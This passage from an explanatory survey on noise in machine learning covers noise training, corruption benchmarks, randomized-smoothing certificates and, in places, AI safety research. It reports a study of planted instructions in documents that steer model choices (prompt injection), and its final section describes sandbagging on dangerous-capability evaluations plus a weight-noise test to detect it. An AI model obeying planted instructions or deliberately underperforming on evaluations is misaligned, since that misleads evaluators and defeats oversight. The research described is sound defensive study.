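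Adding noise after instruction tuning worked even less well. Tao and colleagues continued training the last four layers of finished models on pairs of clean and noisy text. Their robustness measure, which tracks how little the output changes under noise, appeared to improve, but task accuracy fell to nearly 0%. The measure can't detect this failure because a model that gave the same answer to every question would get a perfect score. With a learning rate ten times smaller, the models kept their accuracy on clean text, but accuracy on noisy sentiment examples rose by only 5 to 8 points.

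Tao and colleagues conclude that developers should build in robustness during training rather than afterwards. Timing is probably not the whole explanation, since Rusak and colleagues also started from a trained network. They trained it further on the correct labels and kept half of the images clean, so the training continued to penalize classification errors.

Whether training on one kind of text noise protects against another depends on the model. In a model that represents whole sentences as lists of numbers, training with character changes helped only against character changes. In models that generate text, Tao and colleagues measured how much the next-token probabilities changed when a tenth of the characters were wrong. Further training on text with missing words reduced this change from 0.30 to 0.17 (0 means no change), as much as training on text with changed characters did. As with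 the collapsed models, a smaller change in output doesn't by itself mean that the answers are right.

Speech recognition produces other errors, such as replacing a word with one that sounds the same. *Beyond Clean Text* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, 2026) collected 5,320 sentences from Bangla newspapers and 4,659 from automatic transcripts of television news, and trained models to find the events mentioned in them. Encoders, which process a whole text and label each word, did better than text-generating models on clean sentences but lost much more accuracy on noisy ones. Training on newspapers and transcripts together narrowed the gap considerably. But this also nearly doubled the training data and added examples of television speech, so exposure to transcription errors may explain only part of the improvement.

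Developers can also add noise to a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. Jain and colleagues introduced this method for instruction tuning in 2023 as NEFTune. They drew each noise value uniformly from −1 to 1 and multiplied it by α/√(Ld), where L is the number of tokens, d is the length of each list and α sets the strength. This scaling keeps the total size of the noise about the same for short and long texts. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, NEFTune raised the score of a version of Llama 2 from 29.8% to 64.7%. The gain is evidence that the judge liked the model's answers to ordinary requests more, but it doesn't show that the model handles errors in the text better. Embedding noise slightly shifts the representation of each token, whereas a typing error often replaces one token with several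 others, so there is little reason to expect protection against one to carry over to the other.

### When the disturbance gives away the answer

Noise training can also teach a model to exploit the noise. *Zuse* (Imam, 2026) gives an example from a family of commercial models that read a document and choose among fixed options. A document may contain a planted instruction to pick a certain option. To make the models ignore such instructions, Imam added them to training documents and left the correct answers unchanged.

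With noise training, the share of planted instructions that one model followed fell from 37.6% to 0.2%. But the model was more accurate on documents with planted notes (81.7%) than on clean ones (75.6%). Every note in training had named a wrong option, so the model could learn to rule out whatever the note recommended. Ruling out one wrong option out of three would raise the accuracy of random guessing from 33% to 50%.

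In the derivation of the ridge penalty, the cross term 2(w·x − y)(w·ε) averaged to zero. If the noise ε depends on the correct answer y, that average can be negative, and training then rewards the model for using the noise. A planted note reveals nothing about the answer only if the option it names is right as often as any other, which is a quarter of the time with four equally likely options.

Imam changed the training so that the notes sometimes named the correct option, but did not report how often. The new model followed 16.8% of the planted instructions, although it would have chosen the named option 9.6% of the time anyway. Its accuracy was 71.9% with notes and 75.5% without. These figures look worse but are more believable, because a misleading note should not make a document easier to understand. They come from single training runs by the company that sells the models, and the second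 run also differed in another training setting.

Imam recommends checking whether accuracy rises under attack. This catches a strong shortcut but could miss a weak one. If the notes mislead a model on 5% of documents and help it eliminate a wrong option on another 5%, its accuracy won't change. The largest Zuse model's accuracy fell only from 87.1% to 85.6% with planted notes, but those notes always named a wrong option. A test that also included notes naming the right option would show whether the model was ignoring them.

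### Conditions for a useful gain

Noise training is most dependable against a disturbance that the developer can reproduce. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) found that the training may need few noisy examples. They corrupted between 0% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained ten networks at each level. When salt-and-pepper noise turned a fifth of the pixels black or white in every test image, networks trained on clean images classified about 25% of them correctly. Corrupting 10% to 20% of the training images in the same way raised accuracy to about 91%, and corrupting more added little.

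For strong blur, the same small share raised accuracy on blurred images from about 20% to above 80%. Larger shares reduced accuracy on clean images, eventually by around 20%. The researchers tested each network only on clean images and on the corruption it had trained with, so their results don't show how it would handle a different one.

The strength of the noise also needs tuning for each use. When Ferianc and colleagues reused the best settings from one image data set on another, they worked well for AugMix and for cropping and flipping, but less well for Gaussian input noise. Combining the two best kinds of noise for a task usually improved classification further. Adding a third made the improvement over no noise smaller, perhaps because the three interfered with one another.

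Finally, noise training helps only if the model has room to improve. Tao and colleagues continued training finished language models at the smaller learning rate and measured how often the most likely next token stayed the same when a tenth of the characters were wrong. Models that started below 50% gained 7 to 16 percentage points, while those that started above 60% did not improve.

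## Measuring robustness with noisy inputs

Noise is also useful for testing a finished model. The results show how well the model handles the kind of noise used in the test, but they are a much weaker guide to how it will handle natural changes, such as photographs from a new source.

### Degradation curves

The tester chooses a disturbance that leaves the right answer unchanged, such as Gaussian noise on photographs of animals, then applies it to the test images at several strengths, starting from zero, and records the accuracy at each. Plotting accuracy against strength gives a degradation curve. The table shows invented curves for two models that sort images into ten classes.

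| Noise level σ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 95% | 90% | 85% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 82.5% |
| Model D | 95% | 95% | 95% | 94% | 76% | 40% | 82.5% |

Model C loses five points for every 0.1 of noise. Model D's score barely changes up to σ = 0.3, then drops by 18 points and then by another 36. Their average scores are equal, but a user who expects noise of 0.3 should choose D, and one who expects 0.5 should choose C.

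One way to define the point of collapse, which Borras and colleagues used for analog chips, is the noise level at which accuracy has fallen halfway to that of random guessing. Guessing among ten classes is right 10% of the time, so halfway down from 95% is 52.5%. Model D falls to that accuracy at a σ of about 0.47, and C doesn't reach it in the tested range.

The test images must be new to the model, even if it has trained on the same kind of noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, trained a network on small photographs with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.15. It classified 99.9% of the noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of new images with the same noise. Each point on the curve also depends on the particular random numbers in the noise, so Ford and colleagues measured every point on their curves ten times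 to see how much this mattered.

### Mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) turned this procedure into a standard test, ImageNet-C, which Rusak and colleagues later used to measure the effects of noise training. Its 15 corruptions fall into four groups: pixel noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur, weather, and digital changes such as pixelation and JPEG compression. The benchmark applies each corruption to the ImageNet validation photographs at five severities, which makes 75 test conditions. Some corruptions, such as fog, also vary from image to image. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how models handle unfamiliar ones.

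Some corruptions are harder than others, so the summary score compares each model with AlexNet, an older image classifier. Let Eₛ(c) be the model's error rate on corruption c at severity s, and Aₛ(c) be AlexNet's. The corruption error and its mean are

CE(c) = [E₁(c) + … + E₅(c)] / [A₁(c) + … + A₅(c)]

mCE = (1/15) Σ CE(c)

AlexNet's mean corruption error is 100% by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a more accurate network, scores 76.7%, and its errors on individual corruptions range from 57% for brightness to 89% for glass blur.

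The mean corruption error averages over corruptions and severities, so like any average, it can hide a collapse. Suppose AlexNet is wrong 70% of the time on every corruption. One model is wrong 49% of the time on each, which gives it a mean corruption error of 70%. Another is wrong 45.5% of the time on fourteen corruptions and 98% of the time in fog. Its corruption errors are 65% on each of the fourteen and 140% in fog, so its mean corruption error is also (14 × 65 + 140)/15 = 70%.

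Dividing by AlexNet's errors also changes how much each corruption counts. If AlexNet is wrong on 50% of bright images and 90% of noisy ones, an extra point of error on bright images raises the score 1.8 times as much as one on noisy images. This can reverse a ranking. If model A has errors of 30% on bright images and 70% on noisy ones, and model B has 40% and 55%, then B has the lower plain average (47.5% against 50%), but A has the lower average after the division (69% against 71%). *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports both averages.

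A low mean corruption error may reflect good accuracy on clean images rather than resistance to corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore defined a relative version, which replaces each error rate with its increase over the error rate on clean images. By that measure they found negligible improvement from AlexNet to ResNet, even though the error rate on clean images had fallen from 43.5% to 23.9%.

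Real models show the same unevenness as the invented ones. SqueezeNet, a small network, is slightly more accurate than AlexNet on clean images and has a mean corruption error of 104.4%, but its corruption error on JPEG compression is 134%. When Ford and colleagues trained a network with Gaussian noise, its average accuracy on eleven other corruptions rose from 45.0% to 52.6%, but its accuracy on fog fell from 60.0% to 54.0% and on low contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%.

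Scores also depend on how the benchmark's images are stored. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them as lightly compressed JPEG files, so every corruption includes a little compression. On the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network scored 57% when Ford and colleagues added the noise directly and 10% on the published files, although people can barely see the difference. Noise training also raised the average score less on the published files, from 38.8% to 42.7%. ImageNet-C results from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

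### From random noise to adversarial perturbations

Ford and colleagues also showed that a classifier's errors on images with added random noise can be used to estimate how close an image is to an adversarial perturbation. A colour image is a list of n numbers, so it can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. A decision boundary separates the points that a classifier assigns to one class from those it assigns to others.

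Suppose the boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance d. Gaussian noise moves the image in all n dimensions, but only movement straight towards the boundary can cause an error. The movement in that one direction is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, however large n is. The error rate μ is the chance that it exceeds d:

μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is at distance 0.23.

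Noise with σ = 0.1 typically moves the image much further, by a distance of about σ√n. A 224 × 224 image with three colours has n = 150,528 values, so this distance is 0.1 × 388 ≈ 39. The error at distance 0.23 is therefore about 170 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy copy is. Spread evenly over the image, a change of length 0.23 alters each value by about 0.0006 on a scale from 0 to 1, less than a sixth of the smallest step in an ordinary image file.

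A model can be right on 99% of very noisy copies of an image and still fail after an invisible change, because almost all of the random movement is parallel to the decision boundary, while an attacker can move the image straight towards it. Reducing the error rate in noise increases the distance to the boundary only slowly. If the error rate at σ = 0.1 fell from 1% to one in a million, the distance would only roughly double, from 0.23 to 0.48.

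The formula for d assumes that the boundary is flat over the relevant distances, but neural network boundaries generally curve. If the errors formed a thin spike pointing at the clean image, random noise would rarely hit it, and the nearest error would be much closer than the formula predicts. If errors occurred only outside a large sphere centred on the image, the nearest one could be about 39 away at the same 1% error rate.

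For noisy images, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality makes the assumption about the boundary's shape unnecessary. If μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the sphere example, the clean image is far from any error, but a typical noisy copy is only about 0.16 from one.

To test the flat-boundary formula on clean images, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1% of an image's noisy copies. They then used projected gradient descent, an attack that alters the image step by step in the direction that most increases the network's loss, to search for the nearest error. For networks trained on either clean or noisy images, most distances to the nearest error were close to the prediction. A network trained on adversarial examples deviated most from the prediction, and its errors were further away than predicted.

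One exception was an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which resisted small perturbations but did no better than an ordinary network on noisy images. In another case, 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph were classified as "miniature poodle", which implied that the nearest such error was at a distance of 0.246. The attack found one at 0.189. But when Ford and colleagues counted any wrong answer, the attack found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance estimated from the noise.

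They recommend testing accuracy in noise as a quick check on proposed defences against adversarial attacks. Several published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, had already failed, and none of them improved accuracy in Gaussian noise either. The check isn't conclusive, since the network for handwritten digits would have failed it even though it does resist small perturbations.

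### Corruptions and natural distribution shifts

Users mostly need models to cope with distribution shifts that nobody designed, such as new scenes, lighting or camera angles. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether synthetic tests predict how well models do this. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions, some with artificially altered images and some with unmodified photographs from other sources.

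They first had to separate robustness from general accuracy. Suppose one model falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on new photographs, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still more accurate on the new photographs, but the first has lost much less. Taori and colleagues fitted a curve, β, that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from standard accuracy, using 78 models with no special robustness training. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

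ρ = accuracy on the new photographs − β(standard accuracy)

If ordinary models with 80% standard accuracy typically score 70% on the new photographs, and those with 90% typically score 80%, then the first model has an effective robustness of +5 points and the second has −4.

The natural shift was ImageNetV2, a test set collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on synthetic corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. At 0.24, one measure accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Averaging over many corruptions therefore poorly predicted which models would do unusually well on new photographs.

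One reason may be that standard accuracy left little else to predict. Among ordinary models, it predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly, and even the best of the more accurate models beat the prediction by only about two points. Those models had trained on far more data than usual, the only approach that helped with several natural shifts.

Effective robustness can also mislead on its own. When Taori and colleagues tested models on the hardest of several neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models beat their predicted accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on one data set. But adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were still 8.5 points less accurate on that data set than the ordinary version, because the training had lowered their overall accuracy so much.

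Robustness to some individual corruptions, including brightness and Gaussian blur, predicted robustness to natural shifts better than the average across corruptions did. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici built on this finding in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) by choosing corruptions more carefully. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, grouping two together if training on one tended to protect against the other. They then generated thousands of small benchmarks and compared how much accuracy 21 models lost on these with how much they lost on five natural data sets.

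Benchmarks with more varied corruptions correlated better with the natural data sets. For benchmarks of six corruptions, the average correlation was 0.67 when the corruptions came from two categories and 0.72 when they came from all six categories. Taking three corruptions from every category raised it to 0.75, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for ImageNet-C and a related benchmark. The improvement is modest, since a correlation from 21 models has a standard error of roughly 0.1. On ImageNetV2, the two older benchmarks had higher correlations (0.86 and 0.92, against 0.79).

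These correlations look much higher than 0.24 partly because Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, which can depend on a model's original accuracy, while Taori and colleagues removed that influence. Neither study shows that training on a predictive corruption will help. In the models Taori and colleagues tested, training on brightness changes or Gaussian blur gave no substantial protection against shifts between data sets.

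A corruption test is probably most useful when it closely matches the expected disturbance. Laugros and colleagues cite evidence that accuracy under artificial blur strongly predicts accuracy under real blur.

### Typing errors and altered answer options

A tester can make the noise in text stronger by changing more of the words. In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) mistyped, doubled or deleted letters in 10%, 30% and 50% of the words in multiple-choice questions. They tested twelve open language models with about 1 to 14 billion weights each.

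On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell as the share of mistyped words rose. The largest drop was 10.6%, for Phi-3.5-mini. On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, the largest drop was 9.79%, for Phi-4, one of the biggest models in the study. Larger models were not consistently more robust. Kodavali and Singh do not specify whether the drops are in percentage points.

Some models scored slightly higher with typing errors in the input. These small improvements may be due to chance, since repeating the MMLU test with different random errors gave standard deviations of about 0.5 to 1. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, showed no clear trend, which Kodavali and Singh attribute to the difficulty of the questions. A model that is close to guessing also has little accuracy to lose.

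They also changed the answer options. Replacing the right answer with "None of these", which then became the right answer, caused the largest losses on every test except MuSR. This change is harder to interpret than a typing error because the altered question tests a different skill. The model can no longer recognise the right answer and has to reject all the others.

On MuSR, accuracy rose when "None of these" was the correct answer and fell when it replaced a wrong option. A model biased towards choosing "None of these" would produce both results. Kodavali and Singh found this bias in questions with only two or three choices. Testing only one of the two changes could have made the bias look like robustness or fragility, depending on the change.

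### Irrelevant material in the context

A language model may also receive irrelevant text along with its question, such as a search result on the wrong subject. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added such distractors to eleven existing data sets covering document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. The distractors were random documents, random chat histories and "hard negatives", which are passages that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. The table gives average scores for five of the seven models they tested, all from 2025.

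| Model | No distractor | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Across all seven models, the average score fell by between 7.6% and 80.6%. The largest drop is so big largely because Lee and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals and so depends heavily on the lowest score. The model with that drop, the last in the table, fell from 10.2 to 0.8 on one customer-service task. If that score alone had stayed the same, the drop would have been 43%. The ordinary mean of the model's eleven scores fell by about 45%. A harmonic mean can therefore make a collapse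 on one task look like a collapse on every task, though an ordinary mean can hide it.

Hard negatives lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 84% to 33% on questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7% to 83.2% on competition mathematics. On BBQ, a test of social bias, they lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score from 94.0% to 60.5% and DeepSeek-R1's from 93.0% to 33.7%. With random documents, the two models still scored 90% and 87%. Lee and colleagues argue that even random text can undermine a model's alignment, but the BBQ falls they cite are the ones caused by hard negatives. A test about self-preservation supports their claim better, since random chat lowered Gemini-2.5-Pro's score on it from 84.4% to 53.7%.

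As distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning. Adding more distractors, up to ten, lowered the models' confidence in each word. Giving a model tools such as a search engine and a calculator improved its scores on clean questions but lowered them when there were distractors. Lee and colleagues think models with tools rely too heavily on the tools' output and carry early mistakes into later steps.

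Most attempts to reduce the losses failed. Changing the prompt made little difference for most models, and software that reorganised the context sometimes removed information the model needed. Fine-tuning on examples with distractors usually made performance worse. For Qwen3-4B with hard negatives, it lowered the average from 24.6 to 16.7.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, worked better. Rewarding only correct final answers raised the same average to 31.5. Lee and colleagues then added a second reward for copying or paraphrasing the useful part of the context before answering. Another language model judged whether the passage was the right one. This raised the average to 33.4. For the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B, both rewards together raised the average only from 41.6 to 44.4. Scores without distractors also improved, so some of the gain probably came from better general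 performance rather than ignoring irrelevant text.

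## Guarantees obtained by averaging over random noise

Randomized smoothing can prove that a classifier resists small changes to its input. Testing alone can't prove this, because an attack that finds no error may just have been too weak. The system adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy, and returns the most frequent answer. If that answer wins by a wide enough margin, no change to the image below a certain size can alter the result.

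### The smoothed classifier

Let f be any classifier, called the base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in each of the input's numbers. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c with the largest P(f(x + ε) = c)

Averaging helps because the inputs near an image that a classifier gets wrong may fill very little space. Suppose f misclassifies a thin sliver of the inputs close to a photograph, and random noise lands in that sliver once in 10,000 tries. An attacker can fool f by moving the photograph into the sliver, but almost all noisy copies of the altered photograph still fall outside it, so g gives the right answer.

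Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change g can withstand. Let pA be the probability that f gives the most likely class on a noisy copy, and pB the probability of the runner-up. Then g returns the same class for every input closer to x than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the Gaussian distribution function, as before. For σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.33 and −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65 = 1.16.

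Distance here means Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of length 1 could turn one value from black to white, or change each of 1,000 values by about 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

Lecuyer and colleagues had already proved a guarantee of this kind, but with a smaller radius. Cohen and colleagues also showed that pA and pB alone cannot guarantee a larger radius. Their theorem assumes nothing about f, so it applies to neural networks of any size.

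### Why the guarantee holds

Take an input that is a single number x, and a classifier that answers A below a threshold and B above it. By the formula that Ford and colleagues used for the distance to a flat boundary, the threshold is σΦ⁻¹(pA) away. If an attacker moves x towards it by δ, the probability of A becomes

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − δ/σ)

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, a shift of 1 lowers this probability to 63%. A shift of 1.16 lowers it to 50%, the point at which g changes its answer. With two classes, pB = 1 − pA, so the theorem's formula reduces to the same distance, σΦ⁻¹(pA).

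Ford and colleagues had to assume a flat decision boundary. Cohen and colleagues don't need that assumption, because a flat boundary is the worst case for the smoothed classifier. Suppose an opponent can design f freely, provided that f outputs B on only 1% of the noisy copies of x. To change g's output after a shift, the opponent should place those B outputs where noisy copies of the shifted input are most common relative to noisy copies of the original. That ratio increases steadily in the direction of the shift and is constant in directions perpendicular to it. The opponent should therefore make f output B everywhere beyond a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift. This reduces the problem to the one-dimensional case, however many dimensions the input has.

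With more than two classes, a shift of length δ can lower Φ⁻¹(pA) by at most δ/σ and raise Φ⁻¹(pB) by at most δ/σ. The gap between them therefore shrinks by at most 2δ/σ, which is why the formula has a factor of one half.

### Issuing a certificate

Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. Their program first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to guess which class f returns most often. It then draws 100,000 new copies and counts how often f returns that class. The second sample has to be new because reusing the first would tend to overstate that class's share.

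The program uses the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on pA. This bound exceeds the true pA with probability at most α. The program sets pB to one minus the bound. If the bound is one half or less, the program abstains. Otherwise it certifies a radius of σΦ⁻¹(bound). If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, σ is 0.5 and α is 0.001, the bound is about 0.989 and the radius is 1.145, slightly less than the 1.16 for a pA of exactly 0.99. If 990 of only 1,000 copies agree, the radius falls to about 0.99.

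The sample may overstate pA, so the certificate can be wrong, with probability at most α. This limit applies to each input separately, so a program that certifies 1,000 images at α = 0.001 could issue up to one false certificate on average.

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound on pA is α^(1/n). For α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would raise the limit only to about 4.3σ.

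Replacing pB with 1 − pA simplifies the statistics but discards information. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points out that the simplified formula cannot certify any radius when pA is one half or less, while the full formula still can. For example, with pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.51σ.

### Results on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at radius r is the percentage of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. The table gives this percentage for three versions of the method on ImageNet, with accuracy on unaltered images in parentheses.

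| Radius | Training with noise (2019) | Removing noise first (2022) | Removing noise, with adversarial training (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 (67) | 71 (83) | 74 (79) |
| 1 | 37 (57) | 54 (77) | 64 (79) |
| 2 | 19 (57) | 30 (60) | 40 (68) |
| 3 | 12 (44) | 13 (60) | 29 (68) |

The 2019 figures are from Cohen and colleagues, who trained a ResNet-50 on noisy images and certified 500 test images. At the time, no other method could certify a useful classifier on ImageNet.

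Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, improved on this without training anything. They passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that learns by removing noise, and gave the result to a classifier trained on clean photographs. The theorem still applies because the two models together count as the base classifier. The advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3, their method certified 13%, while the best earlier method certified 23%.

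A diffusion model doesn't recover the original photograph perfectly, so the classifier receives images unlike those it trained on. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for noise that caused the diffusion model to make especially harmful mistakes, and trained the classifier on the resulting images. They tested only 100 images, so the 74% has a standard error of about four points and isn't clearly better than 71%. The difference at radius 3 is much larger than the sampling error.

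Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to both denoise and classify images. They report certified accuracy 5.3% higher on average than that of Carlini and colleagues, with about one eighty-fifth of the computation. Certified accuracy has improved substantially since 2019, but even in the best results in the table, a quarter of images have no correct certified answer at radius 0.5, and about 70% have none at radius 3.

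### More noise, less detail

Raising σ makes larger certificates possible but hides more of the image. In the 2019 results, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. Better noise removal has reduced this loss, but the 2022 system's accuracy still fell from 83% to 60% as the required radius grew.

Too much noise also shrinks the certificates. Suppose class A covers the numbers from −1 to 1, and class B covers everything else. For the input 0, the sampling limit caps the certificate at 0.38 when σ = 0.1. The largest possible certificate for this input is about 0.85 at σ = 0.5 and about 0.48 at σ = 1. At σ = 2, only 38% of noisy copies stay within the range, so g answers B even though f correctly answers A. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses this effect in higher dimensions and finds in one example that the largest certifiable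 radius shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

Cohen and colleagues argue that high-resolution images can tolerate more noise. Averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image produces a 56 × 56 image with a quarter of the noise, so the larger image can carry four times as much noise before its content becomes equally hard to recognise. This allows certificates four times as large. But changing every pixel by a fixed amount also moves the larger image four times as far in Euclidean distance as the smaller one, so the protection per pixel stays the same.

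### Changes outside the certified ball

The certificate covers only inputs within distance R of the original image. Brightening a 224 × 224 colour image slightly, by adding 0.01 to each of its 150,528 values, moves it a distance of 0.01 × √150,528 ≈ 3.9, which is larger than every radius in the table. The smoothed classifier may well handle the brightened image correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee that. It also doesn't cover most rotations, fog or photographs from a new source.

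The same arithmetic makes the guarantee weak against ℓ∞ attacks, which may change every value by up to a fixed amount. A radius of 0.5 covers changes of only up to 0.5/388 ≈ 0.0013 per value, about a third of one step in an ordinary image file. Cohen and colleagues proved that no guarantee based only on pA and pB can cover the whole ball and anything beyond it, so a guarantee against larger ℓ∞ changes would need more information about f or a different kind of noise.

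Researchers have adapted the method to other kinds of changes. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, lists versions for altered image patches and for changes to a few pixels or words, and notes that uniform noise suits attacks limited by the sum of absolute changes. For each version, the developer must still specify the kind of change in advance.

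A smoothed classifier's guarantee doesn't extend to another kind of attack just because the classifier withstood some attacks of that kind. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tested a smoothed classifier with ℓ∞ attacks and compared the results with its Euclidean certificates. The share of attacks it withstood was higher than its certified accuracy in every test, by up to 30 percentage points. But that share counted only inputs the classifier had originally got right, while certified accuracy counted all inputs. The attacks were also generated using a substitute model, and a stronger attack might have succeeded more often.

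### The cost of sampling

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image. Predicting a class without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies of the image, and accuracy was 65%. The program abstained on 12% of images because no class was far enough ahead, but using 10,000 copies reduced this to 1%. An attacker can exploit abstention by changing an image, within the certified radius, so that the winning class is only just ahead. The certificate guarantees that g would still prefer that class, but the program may abstain.

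If the user only needs to know whether an input meets one chosen radius, most of the 100,000 samples are unnecessary. Voráček developed a procedure that checks after every sample whether it can decide, and widens its confidence bounds to allow for the repeated checks. On CIFAR-10, it needed about 530 samples on average for a radius of 0.5, compared with almost 2,000 for an earlier adaptive method. Inputs close to the threshold still need many more samples. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with an approximate calculation of how noise passes through the network, and reports certification nearly ten times faster.

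Another approach avoids sampling. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses networks whose output can change no faster than their input. If the output's sign chooses between two classes and its size is 0.8, no change to the input shorter than 0.8 can reverse the answer. This guarantee requires only one pass through the network and does not involve α. Such networks used to perform poorly on large data sets, but *LipNeXt* reports versions with one to two billion weights that improve certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier networks of this type. This approach restricts the network's design, whereas smoothing works with any classifier.

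### An average of individual guarantees

Each certificate applies to one input, but certified accuracy is an average over test images, so it can hide a whole group of images that the classifier never certifies. A certificate guarantees only that the answer is stable, not that it is correct. If g mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign and the certified radius is 1.16, g is guaranteed to make the same mistake after any change to the image smaller than 1.16.

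Many researchers also report the average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, show that this metric can give a useless classifier a high score. Suppose a test set has two equally common classes and σ = 1. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half the inputs, but with 100,000 noisy samples per input, its certified radius on the other half is the maximum, 3.8, so its average is 1.9. A classifier that is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every input averages only about 1.3.

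This happens because Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy image adds 0.7σ to its radius, as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. Sun and colleagues found that several training methods had increased the average radius on CIFAR-10 but performed worse on hard images than simple training with Gaussian noise. They then discarded hard images during training, gave extra weight to easy ones and changed the training noise, and achieved the highest average radius yet on CIFAR-10. They recommend publishing the distribution of pA across the test images instead of the average radius, so that readers can see how many images have a low pA.

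## Noise inside a model as a test for hidden abilities

Evaluators have also tried adding noise to a finished model's weights to test for sandbagging, which means performing below one's real ability on an evaluation. Companies and governments test models for dangerous skills, such as hacking, and a model that sandbags might reach users with weaker safeguards than it needs. Its developer might make it sandbag to avoid regulation, or it might do so because of something it has learned or read. In one set of experiments, noise raised the scores of sandbagging models and changed those of other models much less. A later study found that noise also raises scores when a model is performing badly for other reasons.

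### Why a rising score might reveal sandbagging

Noise in the weights normally lowers a model's score, because training has tuned the weights to work together. But deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, may depend on a more fragile mechanism than the ability it hides. It may require extra computation, such as taking account of an instruction and picking a wrong answer. If noise disrupts that computation and leaves the ability mostly intact, the model answers correctly. A score that rises under noise would then suggest sandbagging.

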